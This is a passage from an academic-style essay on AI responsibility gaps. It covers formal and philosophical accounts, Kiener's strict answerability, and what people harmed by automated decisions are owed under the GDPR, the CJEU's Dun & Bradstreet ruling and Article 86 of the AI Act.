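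Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to whether being responsible or holding responsible comes first. People who believe in gaps tend to think that responsibility depends on capacities such as control, whatever our practices of holding people responsible are. Oimann and Tollon found no author who believes in gaps but gives priority to these practices. Such a position is possible, though, because the practices include excuses, and everyone involved in a harm might have a good one.

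### Is the problem really about control, or about machines?

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued in 2024 that a lack of control and knowledge can't be what makes responsibility for AI a special problem. Research in cognitive science suggests that people often don't know why they act as they do and have less control over their behaviour than they think. We still hold each other responsible, partly because doing so helps people become better at governing themselves. If imperfect control and knowledge don't rule out responsibility between people, they don't automatically rule it out when someone uses a machine.

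The comparison is limited because a man who snaps at his daughter without knowing why still expresses his own attitude, perhaps one he would rather not have, while a classifier's mistake doesn't express its developer's attitude in this way. The developer's attitude shows in choices such as what to test. But Vallor and Vierkant are right that responsibility has never required complete control, and the strength of the gap argument depends on its account of how much control is enough.

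They call the real problem the "vulnerability gap". Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, which describes a doctoral project they supervise, presents it as an imbalance between AI systems and the people they affect. A patient can suffer badly from a classifier's mistake, but the classifier has nothing at stake. When a doctor makes the mistake, the patient's anger or grief can affect the doctor, who may change as a result. Better explanations wouldn't fix this imbalance. However, the people who build and sell the classifier are vulnerable to other people's anger, so the imbalance is worst when patients have no way to reach them.

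Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the problem isn't specific to machines. If an AI system isn't a responsible agent, its harms come from many people's contributions, which is the old problem of many hands. If it is one, we should think of it like a corporation or another group that can be responsible as a whole. Either way, philosophers already have theories that apply. Llorca Albareda does consider it new that people have to answer for large datasets and for the criteria used in training, and that the systems are so numerous and widespread.

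This fits most commercial systems but not every possible case. A programmer working alone could build a learning robot, collect all its data and run it in her own garden. If it unexpectedly injures a neighbour, no one else shared in the work, but we can still ask whether she had enough control and foresight to be blameworthy.

### Two attempts to redefine the gap

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes to replace it with two others, the "epistemic responsibility gap" (a difficulty in identifying who is to blame) and "control misalignment" (a faulty distribution of control). In the melanoma case, there would be an epistemic gap if the company had kept no record of who chose the images, and a control misalignment if the hospital's doctors could see that the classifier was failing but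 only the company could switch it off.

These concepts are more useful to a regulator than the original, because each suggests a remedy. A regulator can require records or give doctors an off switch. But neither concept matches Matthias's claim, which was that there might be no culprit, rather than one whom no one can identify.

Da Silva keeps the original concern but makes it a matter of degree. On this view, there is a gap when people bear less responsibility under our best theories than we strongly intuit they should. One of Da Silva's examples, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the company's procedures extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual sufficiently at fault to receive what might seem an appropriate penalty. Some people bore some blame, but it seemed too little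 for so many deaths.

The definition depends heavily on the intuitions being right. People may want a culprit simply because a harm is terrible. Da Silva acknowledges that a mismatch is sometimes a reason to give up the intuition. When it isn't, someone who is not fully responsible might fill the gap by doing what a responsible person would do, such as apologising or paying compensation. Maximilian Kiener's strict answerability, a duty to answer for some harms even without fault, is one way of doing this.

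### A formal definition

Some researchers who study joint decisions define a gap more narrowly. In Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if the agent had an option that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. There is a gap when a bad outcome occurs and no one had such an option.

Suppose that agents 1 to n act in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. Let γ mean that the outcome is acceptable and vᵢ stand for agent i's action. Agent i is then responsible when

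¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

In words, the outcome was unacceptable, but given what had already happened, agent i could have guaranteed an acceptable one no matter what anyone did afterwards.

Jiang and Naumov use the example of two factories on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. The result depends on whether the factories choose at the same time or factory B chooses after seeing what A did:

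| A | B | Fish | Responsible if they choose together | Responsible if B chooses second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't dump | Doesn't dump | Live | – | – |
| Doesn't dump | Dumps | Die | No one | B |
| Dumps | Doesn't dump | Die | No one | No one |
| Dumps | Dumps | Die | No one | No one |

If the factories choose at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish live, because the other might dump its waste. If B chooses second and A has held back, B can save the fish, so B is responsible if it kills them. But if A has already dumped its waste, B can't save them, and A could not have guaranteed their survival by itself.

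In the last two rows, Jiang and Naumov hold factory A responsible for the gap, because if A had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their deaths. They call this second-order responsibility and extend the idea to higher orders. They prove that when n agents each act once in a known order, and an acceptable outcome was possible, someone is always responsible at some order up to n.

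The same structure can occur with a medical tool. Suppose a cancer will be caught only if the developer trains the classifier properly and the hospital then takes a clear photograph. If both fail, neither could have guaranteed a correct result alone. But if the developer had done its part, the hospital could have prevented the mistake.

This definition can help people design better procedures, for example by changing who decides last, but changing the order doesn't always work. Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, also from 2025, discusses American states where a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor agree. If both would refuse, neither can save the prisoner alone, whoever decides first.

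The definition is much too narrow to define moral responsibility. If factory A dumps its waste and factory B doesn't, A alone has killed the fish, but A isn't responsible in the basic sense because B might have killed them anyway. Few people would accept that excuse. The definition also leaves out what the factory's managers knew and whether they cared, so a formal gap doesn't show that nobody is to blame.

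### The "Accountability Horizon"

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) makes a more ambitious claim. It presents a theorem that once AI agents become autonomous enough, it is sometimes impossible to divide responsibility legitimately among individuals.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence each other. For example, a diagnostic model might inform a treatment program, whose advice a doctor reviews before sending corrections back to the model. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what people would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. They then set four requirements for dividing responsibility:

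- Only those who causally contributed to an outcome have a share. (They call this "attributability", but it has nothing to do with character.)
- No one's share is greater than the probability of the outcome, given what that person or agent did and knew.
- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 1.

Let Λ be the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in such loops, and n the number of members, human and artificial, in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, only the loop's members have any causal influence, and none of them can have a share of the responsibility above 1 − Λ. Their shares then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. In a loop of three, that threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member's share is at most 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth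 of the responsibility belongs to no one.

The proof has a serious problem. Suppose we sort the outcomes into "harm" and "no harm". If only the loop's members can affect whether harm occurs, the same is true of no harm, so the limit of 1 − Λ applies to both. When Λ is 0.7, each member would have to give each outcome a probability of at most 0.3, yet the two probabilities must add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive the limit from how little each member can learn about the agents' actions, but a doctor may know that harm is likely without knowing what the agents will do.

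The requirements are also doubtful in themselves, because they conflict even when there is one person and no AI. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. The probability of death was one in six, so he could bear at most a sixth of the responsibility, and no one would bear the rest. The example also undermines the paper's claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, which assumes that the relevant probabilities add up to at least 1.

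Even without these problems, the theorem would be hard to apply to real systems. It assumes that the pattern of influence stays fixed and that the loop settles into a single stable state. Agents that take on new tasks and contact new people may satisfy neither assumption. The theorem doesn't cover the melanoma classifier, which doesn't adjust to the doctor's response while making a diagnosis. Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a hospital scoring 0.175 and a trading firm scoring 0.621, both fall below the threshold. They chose those scores for illustration, and they acknowledge that their tests on 3,000 simulated systems check only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real deployments.

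The theorem also treats responsibility as a fixed amount to divide among individuals, but two people who plan a murder together can both be fully to blame for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest assigning responsibility to groups when individual shares fall short. They point out that courts already do something similar through joint and several liability, which can make each defendant liable for the whole of a harm that can't be divided among them.

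## Who must answer when nobody was at fault?

Suppose the company in the melanoma case had done everything well. It trained the classifier on every skin tone, tested it thoroughly and told hospitals how often it would be wrong. The doctor took a good photograph and followed the guidance. The classifier still missed the cancer, because no test is perfect. Nobody deserves blame, but the patient may still feel that somebody owes them an answer.

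In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that the patient is right. He thinks people can have a duty to answer for harm they caused even if they did nothing wrong, and he calls this strict answerability.

### The blameless driver

Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite driving carefully. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the sorrow of someone who wishes their own actions had not contributed to a tragedy. A passer-by might be just as sad, but wouldn't feel agent-regret. Kiener uses the case to ask what the driver owes the child's family.

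According to Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if:

1. they caused it, and
2. they already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. This driver hit one, so he is answerable, even though he met the obligation in full. Under the second condition, people are not answerable for everything they cause. If a woman invites a friend to dinner and lightning kills the friend on the way, her invitation helped to cause the death, but it didn't oblige her to guard against lightning.

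To answer, the driver has to explain what he did, assure the family that he took care and acknowledge his part in the death. If everyone knows he was careful, it may be enough to say that he did his best and couldn't prevent the death. Kiener thinks he owes the family this even if they already know it. An answer doesn't have to be technical. An engineer who can't say why a neural network misread one photograph can still tell the patient how she tested it and why she thought it was good enough.

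Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. In his view, the driver would be answerable only if the accident reflected his judgement, either because the driver stands by his reason for causing it or because he has grounds to change how he makes decisions. The driver had no reason to hit a child, and if he was already careful, he has nothing to change.

Shoemaker and Kiener are partly asking different questions. Shoemaker asks what the accident shows about the driver's judgement, and it shows nothing. Kiener asks what the driver owes the family, which could still be a great deal. But they also disagree about what the driver must answer for. Shoemaker can allow the family to ask about the driver's decisions, such as why he took that road. Kiener thinks the driver must also answer for the death.

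Strict answerability also differs from strict liability in law, under which a court can convict people or make them pay whatever their state of mind, even if they show that they took care. Someone who is strictly answerable can often answer mainly by giving evidence that they took care, which can protect them from blame.

### What bad luck leaves behind

Kiener's argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people don't do what they had reason to do, even if they were justified in not doing it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who should have taken his children to the beach today, but couldn't, ought to take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise.

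The driver took precautions to keep pedestrians safe, but the child died anyway. Kiener looks for the next best thing the driver can do, and first rules out calling the death bad luck that has nothing to do with him. That would be callous, and it would add what Kiener calls "expressive harm", which people inflict when they respond badly to harm they have caused. By answering the family, the driver shows that he takes the death seriously. He also gives them some power over him, because they are entitled to ask and he has to reply. This slightly offsets the imbalance between their suffering and his.

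Gardner's principle gives Kiener's view less support than Kiener needs. The driver was obliged to take precautions and took them, so he has no unmet obligation to make up for. Kiener replies that the driver still failed in another sense, because the precautions didn't achieve their purpose. But a passer-by also had reason to want the child to be safe, and doesn't owe the family an account. Most of the support for Kiener's view therefore comes from the judgement, which is hard to deny, that it would be callous for the driver to walk away. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of that judgement, and admits that this isn't conclusive proof.

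### Two people and one crash

Harm from a machine learning system usually has more than one human cause. Kiener considers several versions of a self-driving car crash in which neither Carol, who engineered the car's software, nor Dan, who owns or operates the car, is at fault.

| How the causes combine | What happens | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Each is enough alone | An anomaly in Carol's software and a combination of Dan's settings each make the car accelerate | Carol and Dan |
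| One is only a backup | Dan's settings make the car accelerate; if they hadn't, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have | Dan |
| Both are needed | Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up; Dan's fuel-efficient tyres grip badly in the wet | Carol and Dan |

When each cause is enough alone, Carol and Dan can each say that the crash would have happened without them. Kiener compares them to two assassins whose bullets hit a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he says that each assassin is fully responsible but not solely responsible. The second assassin's presence gives the first no excuse, so one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too.

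*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends a test of causation that gives the same result. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The anomaly in Carol's software wasn't necessary for the crash, but it was a necessary part of one set of conditions sufficient to produce it. The test avoids the problem with Jiang and Naumov's formal definition, which excuses a factory that killed the fish because its neighbour might have killed them anyway.

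In the backup case, Kiener says Carol isn't answerable because her system didn't cause the crash. But Carol designed the backup to intervene when other systems failed, and Dan's settings did fail. If her system should have slowed the car and didn't, she may have contributed to the crash by omission. Kiener sets omissions aside, but many failures in machine learning are omissions, such as not collecting certain images or not running a test. He needs to explain when failing to prevent a harm counts as causing it.

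If the crash needed both causes, are Carol and Dan each responsible for only part of it? The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution, because they are responsible only for the part of an outcome they cause. Kiener replies that this confuses causing part of something with partly causing it. Two people who each paint half a fence cause different parts of the result. But if two assassins' bullets are fatal only in combination, each assassin partly causes the death rather than causing a part of it.

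Kiener accepts that responsibility may still vary with causal contribution, but it's hard to say how. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol contributes more when her software is enough to crash the car by itself. If causing something means making a difference to it, she contributes more when the crash would not have happened without her. Kiener can leave this unresolved because a person is either answerable or not, though the size of a contribution may affect how strong the obligation to answer is and whom the victims should ask first.

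This is the most convincing part of his account. If two people owe someone an apology, neither can settle the matter by apologising for half. Money is different, because once one person has paid for the damage, the victim can't collect the same sum again from the other.

### Too many people to ask

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of responsibility: being the author of an action and liable for it, having a duty of care, and being obliged to justify oneself. Buddeberg finds that debate about AI concentrates on authorship and liability and, to some extent, on justification. Kiener's theory connects justification to the duty of care, because who has to answer after a harm depends on who had to take care before it.

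Many people have a duty to keep a self-driving car safe. Engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must try unusual situations, and regulators must keep the rules up to date. Interface designers must make warnings clear, users must stay alert, and executives must not let commercial goals override safety. After a crash, everyone in this group who contributed to it, however slightly, has to answer for it. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance", in contrast to the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe.

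He thinks this creates a dilemma, because there are too many people to hold them all answerable in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Neither side of the dilemma is as serious as it sounds. Answering demands much less of people than punishment does, and a public inquiry can question dozens of witnesses about one crash. Answering is harder when a system makes small mistakes every day for millions of users, since no engineer could reply to them all personally. If everyone owes a full answer, a patient who singles out the doctor for questioning doesn't wrong the doctor. If only the doctor then lost a job over it, the injustice would be the dismissal, not the questioning. The choice of whom to ask needn't be arbitrary either, since Kiener says that victims may start with those who have the strongest obligation to answer.

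A bigger problem is that forty people could each truthfully say they did their best, and the patient might still not understand how the cancer was missed. Somebody has to put their answers together, but Kiener's conditions don't require anyone to.

Kiener also argues that a fair and workable system of strict answerability would leave no need for blame, except when the answers reveal that someone was at fault. He challenges people who believe in responsibility gaps to say what would still be missing. He has a point about harms that really are faultless, because a family who want someone to admit wronging them would be asking for a false confession. But they can only be expected to accept this if they trust whoever decided that nobody was at fault.

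### Volunteering to answer

In earlier work, Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and asked whether someone could close one just by declaring "I take responsibility". He concluded that a declaration can make a person answerable, much as a promise creates an obligation. A promise gives its recipient some control over what the promiser must do, and Kiener thinks people who have been harmed have a similar interest in being owed an answer rather than merely happening to get one. Only people who helped to develop or use the system can take responsibility this way, because a stranger's declaration would be irrelevant and perhaps insulting.

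Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons did. Kiener objected that people can't volunteer for blame. He argued that if the commander is not at fault, agreeing to be blamed doesn't make blame fitting, and if the commander is at fault, no agreement is necessary.

An obvious weakness of the proposal is that perhaps nobody will volunteer. Kiener suggested that certain jobs should require people to accept answerability in advance. Critics also say that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener's newer, better reply is that the volunteers were strictly answerable all along. By coming forward, they let others hold them answerable without choosing someone arbitrarily.

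*Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) develops these ideas at book length and draws on the law about waiving state immunity. A state that waives its immunity lets a court hear a claim against it but doesn't create the claim. A developer who comes forward after an accident would be doing something similar.

If someone volunteered to answer, victims would at least know whom to ask. But the person who comes forward may be the most conscientious member of the team rather than the best informed, or a spokesperson the company chose for tact. On Kiener's own theory, the others remain answerable, so they should still face questions after one person volunteers.

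### Delegating to a machine

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility through the decision to delegate. Porter imagines Jacinta riding in her self-driving car when a child runs out from behind some parked cars. Tree shadows make the sensors slow to detect the child, the car alerts Jacinta to take over too late, and it hits and injures the child.

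On Porter's account, Jacinta has delegated the driving to the car. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting gives up control over how it is arranged, but the assistant still acts on the manager's behalf. So losing control is a normal part of delegation and doesn't release the person who delegated. Porter holds that the harm is as attributable to Jacinta, the engineers who set the limits of the car's behaviour and the regulators who approved it as if they had acted personally. A research scientist whose discovery the engineers used isn't included, because the scientist didn't prepare the car to take anyone's place.

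Setting events in motion isn't enough to make someone responsible for what follows. A person who arranges a cricket match isn't responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder. Someone who delegates also authorises a substitute to act in their place.

Porter takes the term "attributability" from Scanlon, for whom it means being open to moral appraisal and to demands for justification. This is closer to Shoemaker's answerability than to his attributability, since the accident may show nothing about Jacinta's character.

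The theory explains how responsibility passes from the car to Jacinta, but not what she then owes. If she had hit the child while driving carefully herself, she would have been in the same position as Williams's lorry driver. So Porter still needs something like Kiener's account to explain what a blameless driver must do.

Porter is also much stricter than Kiener about blame, holding that even a careful Jacinta is to blame for the injury if her purpose in delegating did not justify the risk. She might escape blame if she chose the car to reduce pollution, but not if she just wanted the novelty of riding in it. Yet ordinary drivers also put pedestrians at risk for their own convenience, and few people would blame a careful one for an unavoidable accident. Porter justifies the higher standard by noting that delegation exposes people to harm from a machine that may behave unexpectedly and that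 nobody directly controls. But if the car is safer than Jacinta's own driving, pedestrians have little reason to resent her for using it, whatever her motive.

### Parents, children and programs

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compares developers to parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin, people expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. The parents may not be to blame, but if they only told the child off, as a stranger might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

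Goetze explains this as "moral entanglement", which occurs when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. The child acted alone, but the parents helped to shape who the child is. Developers similarly shape a system by choosing the training data, setting the goal and deciding when training is complete, so their intentions are hard to separate from what the system does. They should apologise, explain what happened and help to put things right when it causes harm, and they can take some of the credit when it does good.

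Goetze even thinks the lorry driver is entangled with his own past self, because it is uncertain what he might have done differently. Kiener's explanation fits the driver better. If investigators proved that the driver could not have saved the child, the uncertainty would disappear, but he would still owe the parents more than a passer-by does.

Entanglement covers some people whom Kiener's conditions leave out, such as an employee who joined the company after the classifier missed the melanoma and so didn't cause the error. Goetze thinks employees can have reason to take responsibility for harm their employer caused even if they had no direct part in it. This seems right if the new employee now runs the team that built the classifier and is the only person there who can explain it.

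It is less clear that Goetze is right about how much people owe. Goetze holds that strong entanglement creates obligations, whereas weak entanglement only provides reasons, and that the strength of the entanglement depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who sees her work as a way to pay the rent might therefore owe victims less than a colleague who takes pride in it, even if they wrote the code together. On Kiener's theory, both would have to answer, because both contributed to the harm and had the same obligation to guard against it.

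### Is it only good manners?

A sceptic could agree that the lorry driver should speak to the family but deny that this has anything to do with responsibility. It may just be a more serious form of the courtesy people show when they say sorry after a train lurches and throws them against a stranger, or when they send condolences to bereaved neighbours.

One difference between the driver's answer and a neighbour's condolences is that the family have a right to the answer. They can demand it, and the driver wrongs them if he refuses. People may think a neighbour cold if she doesn't send condolences, but the family can't demand them. The family can also release the driver from answering, perhaps because they can't bear to hear from him, just as people can release someone from a promise.

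A police officer might give the family a fuller account of the accident than the driver could, but only the driver can acknowledge his own part in it.

This shows that the duty is real, but not that it is a kind of responsibility for the death, since the only witness might also have a duty to tell the parents what she saw. But the driver has his duty because he killed the child, and he must account for his own conduct. That seems enough to call it responsibility, though of a thin kind, since his answer may reveal nothing good or bad about him. Kiener adds that even if strict answerability isn't genuine moral responsibility, it may still give people what they wanted from responsibility.

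When a well-made classifier misses a patient's cancer, whether the patient is owed an answer can affect whether they get one. A hospital that considers an answer a courtesy might withhold it as soon as its lawyers advise against giving it, but if the doctor and the engineers owe the patient an answer, they need a good reason to stay silent.

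## What is a person harmed by an automated decision entitled to be told?

If the doctor and the engineers owe the melanoma patient an answer, they need to know what it should contain. An engineer could accurately describe how the classifier came to label the photograph "benign" without telling the patient what he wanted to know.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives two arguments for making decisions that involve AI explainable. One concerns the people who use the system. Aristotle held that a person can act in ignorance of the instrument they are using. A judge who bases a decision on a risk score without knowing how the program reached it is ignorant in this way, so in a sense she doesn't know what she is doing.

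The other argument concerns the people the decision affects. The defendant can reasonably ask the judge "Why?", and she owes him reasons. If he can't ask, somebody else can ask for him. Coeckelbergh thinks discussions of responsibility usually neglect the people who are owed an answer. He concludes that the aim should be for people to be able to answer such questions, and that technical tools for explaining a model are useful only as far as they help people do so. Whoever answers has to pick out what the other person wants and needs to know, rather than list everything that contributed to the decision.

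But being affected by a decision can't be enough to entitle someone to reasons for it. A baker who opens a shop next door to another baker may ruin her, but doesn't owe her reasons. Kiener's theory suggests a further condition, because it makes people answerable only for harm they already had an obligation to guard against. A bank has obligations to people who apply for loans, such as not judging them on false information or discriminating against them. An applicant can therefore ask for the reasons that bear on those obligations, even if the bank needn't defend its whole business to everyone it turns down.

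Coeckelbergh also asks whether people need explanations or reasons, but doesn't settle the question. A harmed person could be given at least three kinds of answer. A causal explanation describes what produced the output. A justification gives the reasons it was right to use this system on this person and to act on the result. An acknowledgement is an admission, from someone who took part, of what the decision did to the person and of any wrong in it. Someone can give a causal explanation without a justification, like the man in Smith's example who can explain his height but can't justify it. On Shoemaker's account, an angry person seeks acknowledgement, which neither a diagram of the model nor a good argument for using it will provide.

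### One refused loan

Suppose Nadia applies to a bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank's program gives each applicant a score and automatically refuses anyone who scores below 460. Nadia's score is 430:

| Factor | Nadia's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | – | 300 |
| Income (5 points per €1,000) | €30,000 | +150 |
| Time at current address (10 points per year) | 2 years | +20 |
| Missed payments (minus 40 points each) | 1 | −40 |
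| Total | | 430 |

The bank writes to her: "If your income had been €6,000 higher, we would have approved your application." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. The explanation is true because another €6,000 would have added 30 points.

The method also works for models too complicated to set out in a table. If f is the model, x the applicant's details and t the cutoff, the bank looks for the altered details x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is at least t. It can do this by running the model repeatedly with different inputs, without knowing how it works inside. But somebody has to decide what "close" means. Either €6,000 more income or three more years at the same address would have got Nadia the loan, and there is no obvious way to decide which is the smaller change.

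Suppose Nadia has never missed a payment, and a credit agency confused her with someone who has a similar name. With the right information, she would have scored 470 and got the loan. The sentence about her income is still true, but it may lead her to spend a year trying to earn more when she should be asking the agency to correct its records.

Even if the record were accurate, the letter would leave the bank's own choices unexplained. Take the cutoff. Suppose the bank earns €1,000 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €9,000 on one that a customer doesn't. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is

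1,000(1 − p) − 9,000p

which is positive whenever p is below 10%. Say a score of 460 corresponds to a 5% risk of default and 430 to a 7% risk. The bank then expects to make €300 on a loan to someone with Nadia's score, and still refuses it. Its managers might have a good reason, for example that they have limited money to lend and expect €500 from an applicant who scores 460. Or they may have copied the cutoff from another product years ago and never looked at it again. The letter would be equally true in both cases.

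The same goes for the data and the model. Perhaps people who moved house often were worse at repaying loans in the years the training data covers, but Nadia moved to take a better job. A model that used her rent payment record might have given her a higher score. The bank could have used such a model, and Nadia can't tell from the letter whether anyone considered it.

The letter doesn't guarantee that the bank will approve Nadia if she earns €36,000 next year and applies again, because the bank may have raised the cutoff or retrained the model by then.

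### Who has the missing reasons?

The employee who signs the letter probably can't supply any of this. The manager in charge of credit risk can explain why the cutoff is 460. The analysts who built the model can explain why they included time at an address and which alternatives they tried. Only the credit agency can find out how another person's missed payment got into Nadia's file, and the agency should apologise for it. Whoever decided that no employee would look at borderline applications has to defend that decision.

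A language model could write Nadia a more fluent letter, but it would not have access to the managers' reasons unless someone had recorded them. Models also may not describe their own workings accurately.

These people often work for different organisations. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer because of a score calculated by another firm. The scoring firm could explain the score, but presumably only the phone company could say why it relied on that score for a contract costing €10 a month.

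### The right to "meaningful information"

That case led to the most important European ruling on explanations so far. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person subject to such a decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and can usually also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. In such cases, the scoring firm has a duty to explain even though its client made the final choice.

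In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company turned down a customer, CK, for having poor credit. When she asked for an explanation, the scoring firm, Dun & Bradstreet, told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had violated her rights, but the enforcing authority said the firm had already done enough. CK went back to court, where an expert advised that she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores that would let her check the calculation.

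In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step. It also can't refuse by saying that its system is too complicated. The court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation Nadia got.

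Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule denying people access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

So the ruling gives people a right to a fairly selective causal explanation. Nadia would be more likely to find the false record through a separate part of the same right, which lets people see the data a company holds about them and check that it is correct.

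The GDPR requires only limited justification. A company may make fully automated decisions of this kind only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The bank would therefore need a legal ground for leaving Nadia's application to a program, but having one wouldn't show that 460 was a reasonable cutoff. If Nadia contested the refusal, an employee might explain the cutoff to her, though the ruling doesn't require anyone to do so. The ruling also doesn't give her a right to an acknowledgement of wrongdoing. CK did at least get a court's finding that the firm had violated her rights, but that isn't an admission by the firm.

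The GDPR may change. The campaign group EDRi (2026) says a European Commission proposal would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, and would give them more grounds to refuse requests for data. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states seemed to have dropped the changes to automated decisions from an early compromise text. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed on their position in October 2026, with negotiations between the EU institutions still to come.

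### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out many cases in which a person makes the decision with a program's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these, under conditions set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. An organisation must have based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so Nadia would rely on the GDPR if a program had refused her automatically,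 and on Article 86 if a loan officer had used her score to decide.

This comes a little closer to a justification. If a loan officer has to describe the main elements of a decision, she may have to say what she considered besides the score and how much she relied on it. But the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may not know why the developer chose certain data. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, and then complain to a regulator. Such an explanation would have to include some of the bank's reasons for trusting its system. BEUC is asking for official guidelines to this effect, but the text of Article 86 doesn't clearly require that much, and it doesn't mention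 acknowledgement.

It is also unclear when people can start using the right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives the same date for this article. But an amending law in July postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. That law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't mention Article 86. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, it has probably been formally in force since August 2026 but will be of little use before December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, so a private bank that keeps its old scoring program might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

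Neither law would help the melanoma patient much. A doctor made the decision, so it probably wasn't solely automated, and the AI Act generally regulates diagnostic software as a medical device rather than under Annex III. The patient would have to rely on other law, or on the moral claim that Kiener defends.

### Can people use these explanations?

Sceptics may doubt that telling people any of this helps, because most people can't follow how a model works and wouldn't know what to do with the information. This is a strong objection to disclosing everything. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues) distinguishes making information available from making it understandable, and a bank that published its source code would do only the first.

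The argument is weaker against a short answer to a particular question. Coeckelbergh cites research by Tim Miller which found that people explaining things to each other don't generally give or expect complete causal chains. They select a few causes, depending on what they think the other person believes. By that standard, the bank's letter to Nadia isn't inadequate just because it is short.

People have also used such information. CK didn't need to understand the scoring method to notice that a firm which rated her credit as very good had somehow caused her to be refused a phone contract. Uber drivers have requested their data to defend their rights as workers (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). But CK needed a regulator, several courts and an expert, and more than five years after she won in 2019, judges were still working out what the firm had to tell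 her. A right that takes this much effort to enforce will mostly help people who have the support of a lawyer or an organisation.

These cases don't show how well a typical applicant would understand a counterfactual explanation. Coeckelbergh recommends asking the people affected what kinds of explanation they need. A bank could also test its letters by asking applicants whether a letter was clear and whether they could spot an error in their file after reading it. Nadia would have found her letter clear, but if it had also listed the missed payment, she could have told the bank that the debt wasn't hers.

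## What stops organisations from being called to account for their systems?

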